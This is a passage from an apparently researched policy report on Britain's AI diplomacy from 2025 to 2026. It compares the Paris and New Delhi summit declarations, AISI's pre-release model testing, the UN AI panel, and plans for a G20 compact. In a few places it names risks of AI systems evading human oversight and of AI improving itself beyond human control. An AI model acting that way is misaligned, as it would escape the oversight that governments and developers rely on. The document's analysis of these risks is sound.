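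A more limited version of this explanation fits the evidence better. An unnamed Labour MP told The Guardian that the UK had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". The MP feared that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic might cut off AISI's access to their latest models if Britain seemed too keen on regulation. AISI has no power to demand that access, so staying close to Washington could itself have been a security decision, which would be consistent with No 10's reference to the "national interest".

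The American refusal also made it much easier for the UK to reject a text that ministers already thought inadequate. If the United States had signed, the UK would have been the only G7 country to refuse. The American refusal would explain why the UK stayed out when other countries with similar security concerns did not, and this explanation is consistent with the government's complaint about the text being sincere. It is an inference, because no published document or named official confirms that the American position affected the decision. A record of what Kyle's team asked the French to change on 10 February, before Vance spoke, would be a good test of it.

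## Why did the UK sign the New Delhi declaration a year later?

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Before the summit, an Indian government press release, *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 reflects India’s growing role in global AI discussions* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), said the aim was to produce recommendations for long-term governance "rather than framing immediate binding regulations". *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people had expected. The UK and the United States both endorsed it.

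### What the declaration contains

The official text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers seven themes, which it calls "chakras". Each theme comes with at least one initiative:

- on access to AI resources, a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI;
- on economic growth and social good, a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy;
- on secure and trusted AI, a "Trusted AI Commons" of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice;
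- on science, a network of research institutions;
- on social empowerment, a platform for exchanging lessons;
- on human capital, principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development;
- on energy efficiency, a set of guiding principles and a guide to AI infrastructure.

The signatories "take note of" most of these and "recognize" the others, but adopt none of them. Diplomats normally use "take note of" to express neither approval nor disapproval. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times. The repetition has little legal effect, but it may have reassured governments that distrust international rules.

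The passage on security is two short paragraphs. The signatories say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise "the importance of security in AI systems". The second phrase most naturally refers to protecting AI systems from attackers. The UK's complaint in Paris was about the threat AI poses to national security. The New Delhi text does not mention any such threat, nor does it mention cyber attacks, weapons, crime or loss of control, and it does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

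The New Delhi declaration is also much gentler on companies than the 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which countries said that developers of unusually powerful AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

The declaration doesn't mention human rights or ethics either. Nolan described it as covering ethical safeguards and transparency, but neither term appears in it. Its main subject is sharing AI's benefits.

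News reports again gave different signatory totals, this time mainly because more countries joined. Dawn counted 86 countries when the text came out. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The foreign ministry's list adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, for a total of 90 countries. Russia and Ukraine are both on it, as are Iran and Israel. China also endorsed the text, although it was largely absent from the summit, partly because of Chinese New Year, according to the trade body techUK (2026). A declaration that all these governments could accept was unlikely to include much about hostile states.

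### The four texts side by side

The table covers the main text of each summit. For Seoul it combines the leaders' declaration and the ministerial statement.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named security threats | Risks in cyber security and biotechnology, disinformation, issues of control | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades human oversight | Risks to "information integrity" | None |
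| Commitments to act | Build a shared understanding of frontier risks, develop national policies, meet again | Identify thresholds for severe risk | Keep addressing risks to information integrity, start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No specific action |
| Bodies endorsed | A research network on frontier AI safety | National AI safety institutes and cooperation between them | The planned UN bodies, an energy observatory | No existing body; notes new voluntary platforms |
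| Rights and ethics | Human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy | Human rights and democratic values | Human rights, "ethical" AI | None |
| Inclusion | Welcomes help for poorer countries | Fair sharing of benefits, digital divides, skills | Access to AI is the first of six priorities | Access and shared benefits are the main subject |
| Endorsed by the UK | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Endorsed by the US | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

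The UK complained about how the Paris statement handled governance and national security, and the New Delhi declaration is weaker on both. It does not contain the word "governance", and it is the only one of the four that names no danger.

Others made the same criticism of the New Delhi declaration that the UK had made of the Paris text. Mark Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign in Paris. He told Nolan that people at the summit had talked informally about national security risks and loss of control more urgently than before, but that the official outcome left both out.

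In New Delhi, companies separately agreed to publish anonymised information on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in under-represented languages. Neither promise limited the risks of their models, whereas at Seoul companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a limit.

### What did the UK say at the time?

David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Narayan, the AI minister, led the British delegation. On the summit's first day, the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) set out their aim of promoting AI as a source of growth, jobs and better public services around the world. They also brought support for three development projects: a hub for 40 African languages, a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, and an observatory on responsible AI in South and Southeast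 Asia.

In the press release, Lammy referred to "robust and fair safety standards", but the government did not mention national security or the declaration. It listed Paris among the summits at which the UK had "consistently shaped the global agenda", even though the UK had rejected that summit's main text.

Narayan gave a fuller view four days after the declaration came out, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He said the international conversation had moved from abstract, very long-term questions to the harms people experience now, such as risks to children and violence against women and girls, and called this "a very helpful shift". He praised the Bletchley summit as a remarkable moment of British leadership but called its discussion "very insular, elite". According to NDTV, he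 had made a similar point about abstract discussions of risk while in Delhi.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with the government's complaint in February 2025 that a summit text avoided the harder questions. Narayan was now partly agreeing with critics who had said in 2023 that the Bletchley summit neglected harm "in the here and now". But he still cared about security. Later in the same hearing, when an MP asked why AISI had changed its name, he said that AI increasingly had national security implications, which the government wanted "front of mind" for the institute.

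Lord Rook, a committee member, asked whether the UK was still taking a leading role in the international conversation. In reply, Narayan cited AISI, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, and the International AI Safety Report, which the UK had helped to present in Delhi, but he did not mention the declaration. Neither this evidence on the summit nor the press release explains why the UK endorsed the declaration, so the reasons have to be inferred.

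### Was there less to object to?

The Paris signatories took positions on many subjects that the New Delhi declaration leaves out, including market concentration and the role of the UN. If the UK disliked particular passages on these subjects, it had no reason to refuse a text without them.

A March 2025 answer from Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, gives some support for this. According to Parallel Parliament, she said the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but could not reach agreement on all parts. The UK had evidently tried to change the wording. The government was still citing opportunity a month after the Paris summit, so an economic objection may have lasted longer than No 10's standard explanation suggests. The New Delhi text is very friendly to business and would have met such an objection.

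This explanation fits the official reasons less well, since both concerned things the Paris statement lacked. The government could reply that the two texts had different purposes. The Paris statement was meant to address global governance, and the UK thought the result was unclear. The New Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading the use of AI, so it contains no account of governance to criticise. This defence is fair on governance but weak on national security, because the declaration has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI" where the signatories could have named a threat in a few words.

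It's not known whether the UK asked for the declaration to say more about security. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February that is almost identical to the final text. The UK therefore had at least a week to see how little the declaration said about security. If it asked for more after that draft, the request failed.

### Did the missing UN references matter?

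DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) called it "particularly striking" that the declaration did not mention the UN's scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue, which was due to meet in Geneva that July. The Paris statement had mentioned both. The New Delhi declaration referred only to "existing international and other initiatives".

The omission removes one possible British objection, but there is little evidence that the UK asked for it. The issue also mattered less by then, because the UN General Assembly had since created both bodies and a summit text could no longer do much to help or hinder them.

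The Americans had a much clearer reason to want the UN left out. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who headed their delegation, attacked the Global Dialogue by name. He said that such forums maintained "a general atmosphere of fear" and added, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

### Did the American signature decide it?

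Few people expected the United States to sign after that speech. On Friday 20 February, Common Dreams reported that it apparently would not. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was already "huge consensus" and that he was trying to add more countries. The same day, the United States and India published a separate declaration in which they promised an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* reported. By Saturday night, the United States had also endorsed the summit text.

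Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while it opposes formal global structures. The declaration's wording supports this. It does not mention the UN or governance, and it avoids "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words that American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. India had settled on this language by 10 February, so the wording was not a last-minute change to win over the Americans, though India may have written it with them in mind.

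The American decision to sign made it harder for the UK to refuse again. In Paris, the US had also declined to sign. All the other G7 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so the UK would have been the only member to stay out, and it would have had to explain why it rejected a text that even the Trump administration accepted.

The UK and the United States made the same choice at all four summits. This is weaker evidence that the UK follows Washington than it seems, because most close British allies also signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The timing in New Delhi may even be evidence against the idea. If British ministers had agreed to sign before Saturday, they did so when the United States was expected to stay out.

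Lord Rook told Narayan about rumours that the UK was backing the United States as "the main horse in this race" because it wanted a technology deal. Narayan replied that in Delhi he had met the Indian government and ministers from Australia, France and Norway. Those meetings show that the UK was talking to other countries, but not whose position influenced it most.

### Did the UK want to please India?

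The UK had strong commercial reasons to make the summit a success. In the press release of 16 February, the government said British firms earned more than £47.5 billion from business in India, and that Indian firms had announced £1.3 billion of investment during Starmer's visit to Mumbai the previous October. The two countries had also signed a free trade agreement in July 2025. Lokmat Times' *India-UK FTA, fantastic foundation* (2026) quoted Lammy as saying the agreement would be a basis for more cooperation on technology. On the evening of 19 February, the British High Commission held a large reception in Delhi, where Lammy appeared in conversation with Sunak, according to the UK government's *UK showcase demonstrates AI leadership and partnership with India* (2026).

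Refusing India's declaration in the same week would have been embarrassing, and signing it required almost nothing of the UK. But the UK also values its relationship with France, and it still refused to sign in Paris. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so the UK had already turned down a text that India helped to produce. Good relations with the host probably made signing more attractive in 2026, but they can't explain the difference between the two decisions unless combined with another factor, such as the new trade agreement or the milder text.

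### Did ministers expect less from a declaration?

After the Bletchley summit, the government told Parliament that the declaration captured a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action. A government that sees declarations this way has a reason to refuse a weak one, since it might become the starting point for the next negotiation. By 2026, ministers may have seen signing the summit declaration as a courtesy to the host and done their security work through other channels.

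There was plenty of such work, and none of it required the agreement of 90 countries. AISI was testing models, and the UK provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which covers the severe risks that the declaration left out. Lammy mentioned a technology security initiative that he had signed with India as foreign secretary. Nolan reported that during the summit India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure computer chip supplies against Chinese competition, which already included the UK.

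The ministers had changed too. Kendall had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, and Narayan had taken up his post in September 2025. Neither had been involved in the Paris refusal, and they may have been less worried about wording. On the other hand, Twycross had written as recently as July 2025 that British legislation on AI must fit within "a broader global approach to AI security", which the New Delhi declaration did nothing to create.

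### What the two decisions can prove

The government said it refused to sign the Paris declaration because the text was weak on national security and unclear about governance. Within about a year, it signed the New Delhi declaration, which was weaker and less clear. Either something else contributed to the Paris refusal, or the government's standards changed.

Signing in New Delhi doesn't show that the UK's stated reasons for not signing in Paris were false. Ministers may have sincerely wanted more on security in 2025, then decided a year later that a summit declaration was the wrong place to pursue it. They may also have thought the Paris text more important, because it dealt with governance and came when the future of the summits was still undecided.

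Too much changed between the two summits to isolate one cause. The host and the ministers were different, the text contained fewer commitments, and the American government was willing to sign. The effects of the last two changes are especially hard to separate, because the milder text probably made the United States more willing to sign. A case in which the United States refused to sign a text that was strong on security would be more informative, because the UK would have to choose between acting on its stated reasons and siding with its closest ally.

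## What did the UK mean by practical clarity on global governance?

The government complained in February 2025 that the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance", and ministers were repeating the phrase to Parliament five months later without defining it. They may have wanted to know which body would do what. The UN, the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the summits all dealt with AI by then, and the Paris signatories didn't explain how the UN's planned panel and dialogue would fit with the rest. Or ministers may have wanted the signatories to say what anyone would do about a dangerous AI system.

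Four questions can test a text for clarity in that second sense. They are an outside interpretation, and no minister has adopted them:

- Who must act?
- What risk triggers the action?
- Who checks?
- What follows a failure?

Suppose testers find, a week before a company releases a model, that the model can take over a hospital's computer network on its own. Under an agreement that answered all four questions, the developer would have to add safeguards because the agreement listed that ability as a trigger, and an outside tester would check that the safeguards worked. The developer would also know the penalty for releasing the model anyway, such as a fine or a ban on sales. The Paris signatories did not agree to any rules like these.

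Governments at Bletchley and Seoul had not answered all four questions either. The AI companies' promises at Seoul came closest, though each company judges its own compliance. The UK must have meant something less than answering all four by "practical clarity", because otherwise it should have refused the Bletchley Declaration, which it had drafted. The arrangements it built or joined from 2023 onwards are the best guide to what it meant.

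### Testing models before release

AISI's tests of unreleased models are the UK's most practical contribution. Cavanaugh and Singer compare them to crash-testing a car, which somewhat overstates AISI's power, because it relies on developers to share their models voluntarily and cannot block the release of a model that fails.

The UK has a similar arrangement with the United States, a memorandum of understanding on testing that the two governments signed in April 2024. The memorandum is not a treaty. That November their institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They looked at its abilities in biology, cyber security and software development, and at how well its safeguards held up.

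These arrangements make it clear who checks a model and roughly when, but the companies and, increasingly, the US government decide whether the check happens at all. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government had spent recent weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Some of the talks took place at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had gathered leading developers, and others at the UN General Assembly in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The talks succeeded, but the UK needed them because it has no right to this access.

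Voluntary testing still has value because developers can fix the weaknesses AISI finds, and ministers learn about new AI abilities before criminals do. Cavanaugh and Singer also point to an economic benefit, saying that an industry of more than 12,500 people who test and assure AI systems has grown up around the institute.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The UK also tests models with a wider group of countries through an international network of AI safety institutes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* traces the network to that statement and to the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who announced it at the summit. Italy and Germany signed the statement but did not join the network, and Kenya took the remaining place.

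The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. They described themselves as technical organisations. China and India are not members. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the members agreed to prioritise research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret test results, and global inclusion. The United States was the first chair.

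For their first joint exercise, several institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in different languages and how often it made things up when answering from a given document. In 2025 the network moved on to AI agents, with tests on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber security.

The institutes wanted to find out whether they could get comparable results, not to decide whether Llama was safe to release, since anyone could already download it. A model's score can change with the wording of a question, the number of attempts the model gets or the way a tester marks the answers. If testers in London and Tokyo score the same model differently, neither government can easily use its result to persuade the other that the model is dangerous.

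In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said that priorities had evolved and that the science of testing had to keep pace with the technology. The new name omits the word "safety", which AISI had dropped from its own name ten months earlier. It describes the members' technical work more accurately. It may also have made it easier for the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety, to stay in the network, though no official has said so.

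In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. As AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, the guidance is for independent evaluators. It covers how to:

- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks;
- make results comparable, for example by using the same settings and scoring rules;
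- get the best performance out of a model, so that the test does not understate what it can do;
- keep proper logs and track down errors.

Individual institutes published advice on questions the network had left open. Canada's institute recommended as much transparency as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to begin with the decision a test will inform, and to ask which results would change the next step. That is close to asking what risk should trigger action, but the French institute left the answer to whoever commissions the test.

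The guidance makes evaluation more reliable but puts no duty on developers, and it leaves governments to decide what to do when a model does badly.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can't agree on what level of capability is dangerous unless they roughly agree on what models can do. The UK commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit to help build that agreement. Cavanaugh and Singer say that more than 100 AI experts worked on it, with advice from a panel nominated by over thirty governments. The report brings together published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers might reduce them, but it doesn't recommend policies.

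The report is useful to a government that wants to set a threshold because it collects the evidence in one place and shows where experts disagree. But its mandate doesn't include deciding how much risk is too much. That is a political choice, which the ministers who promised in Seoul to work on it haven't yet made.

### What position did the UK take at the United Nations?

The Paris signatories backed two UN projects, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UK didn't resist these projects, which it might have done if it had objected to that part of the statement.

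The General Assembly agreed the rules for both in August 2025. Their stated purpose was to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the panel reports to the Assembly up to twice a year (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). A June 2025 draft had limited the work to non-military AI (United Nations, 2025).

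On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted on the panel's members. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one to record its objection. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments with 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The UK did neither, so it presumably voted in favour.

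The British representative then argued that people would have to trust the panel's independence and scientific rigour before they used its reports. He urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The G77, a group of developing countries, wanted a fair part in shaping AI governance.

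The UK asked how a new international body on AI would work, but did not ask it to set rules for developers or penalties for breaking them. This is the most useful public clue to what practical clarity meant, although the representative didn't use the phrase and was speaking a year after Paris, under a different technology secretary.

The vote also weakens two explanations for the Paris refusal, that the UK objected to any UN role in AI and that it was following Washington. The vote was a good opportunity to voice such an objection, but the UK supported the panel and parted with Washington in public, nine days before India published the New Delhi declaration. However, the UK gave up little by supporting the panel, because the panel only assesses research and the United States was almost alone in opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*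 quoted the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that the panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. They talked mainly about gaps between countries, capacity, human rights and the protection of children. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) described a widening gap between the two AI superpowers and other countries, including middle powers. The co-chairs summarised areas of agreement but assigned no tasks. The February statement remains the clearest public account of the UK's position on the UN's work.

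The table applies the four questions to these arrangements, with the Paris statement and the Seoul company promises for comparison.

| | Who must act? | What risk triggers action? | Who checks? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | Signatories, in general terms | No specific level of risk | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul company promises | Companies that signed | Thresholds each company sets | Mostly the company itself | The company promises to hold the model back |
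| AISI's pre-release tests | Developers that agree to take part | A planned release, not a level of risk | AISI, sometimes with its US counterpart | The developer decides |
| Network of institutes | Nobody; guidance for evaluators | None | Institutes compare methods | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody | Describes risks, sets no threshold | Experts review the evidence | Nothing |
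| UN panel and Dialogue | Nobody | None so far | The panel assesses research | Nothing |

The UK put most of its effort into who tests AI models and how, and did very little about what happens when a model fails. This may be because testing is what Britain does best, while penalties would fall mostly on American companies. The UK had also tried to go further on what should trigger action. The thresholds discussed at Seoul would have been a big step towards practical clarity, but the Paris signatories dropped the subject. British officials may have had that omission in mind, though they have never confirmed it.

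### Kendall's speech and the turn to leverage

On 28 April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, gave a speech on AI at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. It was the fullest account a minister had given since the Paris summit of AI and Britain's place in the world. The published text, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), does not mention the UN or any of the four summits. It uses the word "governance" once, in describing how some other countries understand AI sovereignty.

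Kendall started from the concentration of power, saying that five companies controlled 70% of the world's computing capacity for AI, up from about 60% a year earlier. She argued that AI sovereignty for Britain meant depending less on others in the areas that matter most, rather than building everything at home, to gain "greater control and greater leverage". To have leverage, she said, a country needed to be "an indispensable partner".

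She proposed two ways to achieve this. The government would back British AI companies, with £500 million through a new fund called Sovereign AI and a plan for AI hardware. She said that winning 5% of the global AI chip market would bring in $50 billion. The UK would also work more closely with other "middle power" nations on joint investment, security and standards for how AI is used. She listed existing partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and offered AISI's experience of testing models. She promised that the network of institutes would publish good practice in July, which it did.

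Kendall said none of this should weaken the "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, and that "stronger nations make for better allies". She also rejected calls to pause AI development as a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests.

If a shared rule required every developer to report dangerous abilities, the UK would learn of them along with everyone else. With leverage, the UK hears about them because developers value AISI's tests or because Washington values the alliance. This can work quickly and doesn't need 90 governments to agree. But leverage helps only countries that have something to offer, and it lasts only as long as others want what they offer. Kenya, for example, belongs to the same network as the UK but has much less to bargain with.

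Cavanaugh and Singer defend this approach, arguing that strong British companies give the UK something to offer the United States and China in return for their AI capabilities, and that industrial strength and diplomatic influence support each other. That may prove right over several years, but the short-term evidence is mixed. AISI's early access to Mythos suggests that its expertise matters a great deal, but six months after the speech the government was having to negotiate to keep such access.

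Ministers complained in 2025 that a global text was unclear. In 2026, their main response to the same security concerns was to try to increase Britain's influence, though Kendall still wanted to develop common standards with like-minded countries. Burnham's government has since returned to seeking a broad agreement, through the Manchester Compact.

### Where was the UK's own AI law?

Critics can reply that the UK asked others for clarity before it had set out its own AI law. In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included a pledge to seek "the appropriate legislation to place requirements" on developers of the most powerful AI models, as BusinessCloud reported. Such a law would specify who must act and could settle the other three questions too. The government hadn't published a bill when the UK refused to sign the Paris statement seven months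 later.

In July 2025, in the letter that repeated the complaint about practical clarity, Twycross told Lord Effingham that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". The next King's Speech, in May 2026, still contained no AI bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called the absence conspicuous. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that the government had chosen to put AI measures into laws for particular sectors, including powers to let businesses test new products in controlled conditions.

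Ministers have given several reasons for the delay. In September 2026 Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, at the Labour conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks being sued by the owners, which is different from being forbidden to train it. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would not address models that companies train abroad and sell in the UK, which pose most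 of the risk.

One of the government's better arguments compares AISI with the nineteenth-century factory inspectorate. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers early in that century, but that they achieved little until inspectors began to enforce them in 1833. On this view, AISI's expertise has to come before any law that relies on it. The comparison also supports the critics, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI has none.

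The government also argues that countries must act together. When MPs asked Burnham on 30 November whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee had called in September for a comprehensive law with stronger independent oversight. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, and it has set no timetable for a bill.

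The UK's position could be circular, because it is waiting for an international agreement before it legislates, while international texts on AI usually leave the details to national law. If every country with a large AI market took the same position, none would legislate first.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a blunter reason on 6 December. He said that the UK might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to regulate frontier AI, and that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). In the same interview he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also feared that AISI would lose its early access if the UK set up a new regulator,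 Constantin noted. Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds and Metreweli don't strictly contradict each other, since a norm can be voluntary, but Reynolds ruled out a legal requirement, which would be the surest way to create that norm.

The fear of losing access is reasonable for a country that builds few frontier models itself, but the size of the loss is hard to judge. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The EU, unlike the UK, has a dedicated AI law. The comparison can't isolate that law's effect, but it suggests some delay rather than a general loss of access.

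The government may also be gaining some of these powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and water. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to help ministers understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly. She argues that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based, and that ministers could then inspect it, require it to test its models and penalise it if it refused.

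If Smith is right, the clause would go further towards answering the four questions than anything the UK has signed internationally. It would apply to developers, the government would do the checking, and refusal would have consequences. The level of risk that triggers the powers would probably depend on the secondary legislation, and they would cover only models used in essential services. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November. Burnham told MPs that the bill doesn't fully address the wider challenges of AI, and Byrne maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

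## What is the UK asking the G20 to agree in 2027?

In April 2026 Kendall wanted the UK to gain influence over AI by making itself indispensable to other countries. By the end of the year the government was asking the G20 to agree common rules. Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, had made an early case for them on 6 July in *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026), calling for international rules on AI before the world suffered AI's equivalent of Hiroshima. She described a "perfect storm" of geopolitical instability, economic coercion, technological change and climate damage. She also wanted Britain to work more closely with Europe and to cooperate more outside the big trading blocs.

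Burnham gave his first speech as prime minister two weeks later, on 20 July, according to ECFR's *Middle powerhouse*, and Miliband took over Cooper's job. The call for rules therefore predates the change of government, though Burnham has since turned it into a plan.

### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in that a few countries lead, they distrust each other, each fears that restraint will help its rivals, and a mistake by one could harm everyone.

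But the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 was a government's deliberate use of a weapon in war. British ministers worry more about criminals misusing AI or a system that nobody can control. Governments also built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies build most frontier AI and sell it for ordinary work. Inspectors can weigh and track the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, but anyone with enough storage can copy an AI model.

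Nuclear history also suggests that a disaster may not produce rules quickly. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, was not founded until 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. The first treaty restricting nuclear tests came in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. That gives Cooper's argument some support, since leaders acted before a disaster happened, though they had a bad scare first.

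Chatham House (2026) was more pessimistic in a March report, arguing that the current political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible" because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. It advised states and companies to prepare for a possible AI-driven crisis and to plan how to push for coordination afterwards. The UK could follow both pieces of advice. Even a weak agreement in 2027 would give governments a text to strengthen after a serious incident.

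### From New York to the Manchester Compact

Burnham took the idea to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He offered the UK as an "honest broker" that could draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. He argued that Britain was well placed because it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU, and worked with China, India and Brazil. Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

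The UK has unusually wide connections, but it is not a neutral broker. It relies on American companies for early access to their models, and it has raised security concerns about two other G20 members, China and Russia. The NCSC has named China as the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, accused Russian agencies of spreading disinformation in Britain and said that AI would "multiply the threat" from hostile activity.

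The day before Burnham spoke, Norway and Finland launched a similar call for international control of AI. More than 20 countries joined it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news report. Its leaders wanted mandatory safety testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). Burnham has not asked for mandatory testing or a new institution.

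In his speech of 12 October, Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain could not be "an isolated island" when developers openly distribute increasingly capable models, and that Burnham had therefore made AI a central focus of the G20 presidency. He wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". This was a marked change of emphasis from February, when he had welcomed a move away from abstract, long-term questions about AI, although he also spoke at length in October about jobs, children and the abuse of women. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves the government to decide when a law is necessary.

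Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The Prime Minister's Office summarised his central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

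In April Kendall described foreign interest in AISI as a source of influence. She told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries to support an agreement for everyone, the Manchester Compact, which he wants to conclude during the UK's G20 presidency. The leaders' summit will be in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

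### What would the four guardrails require?

Burnham set out four guardrails for the compact, each in a sentence or less. He did not say whether the compact would be a treaty or a declaration, or which AI systems it would cover. In October Breese reported that the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

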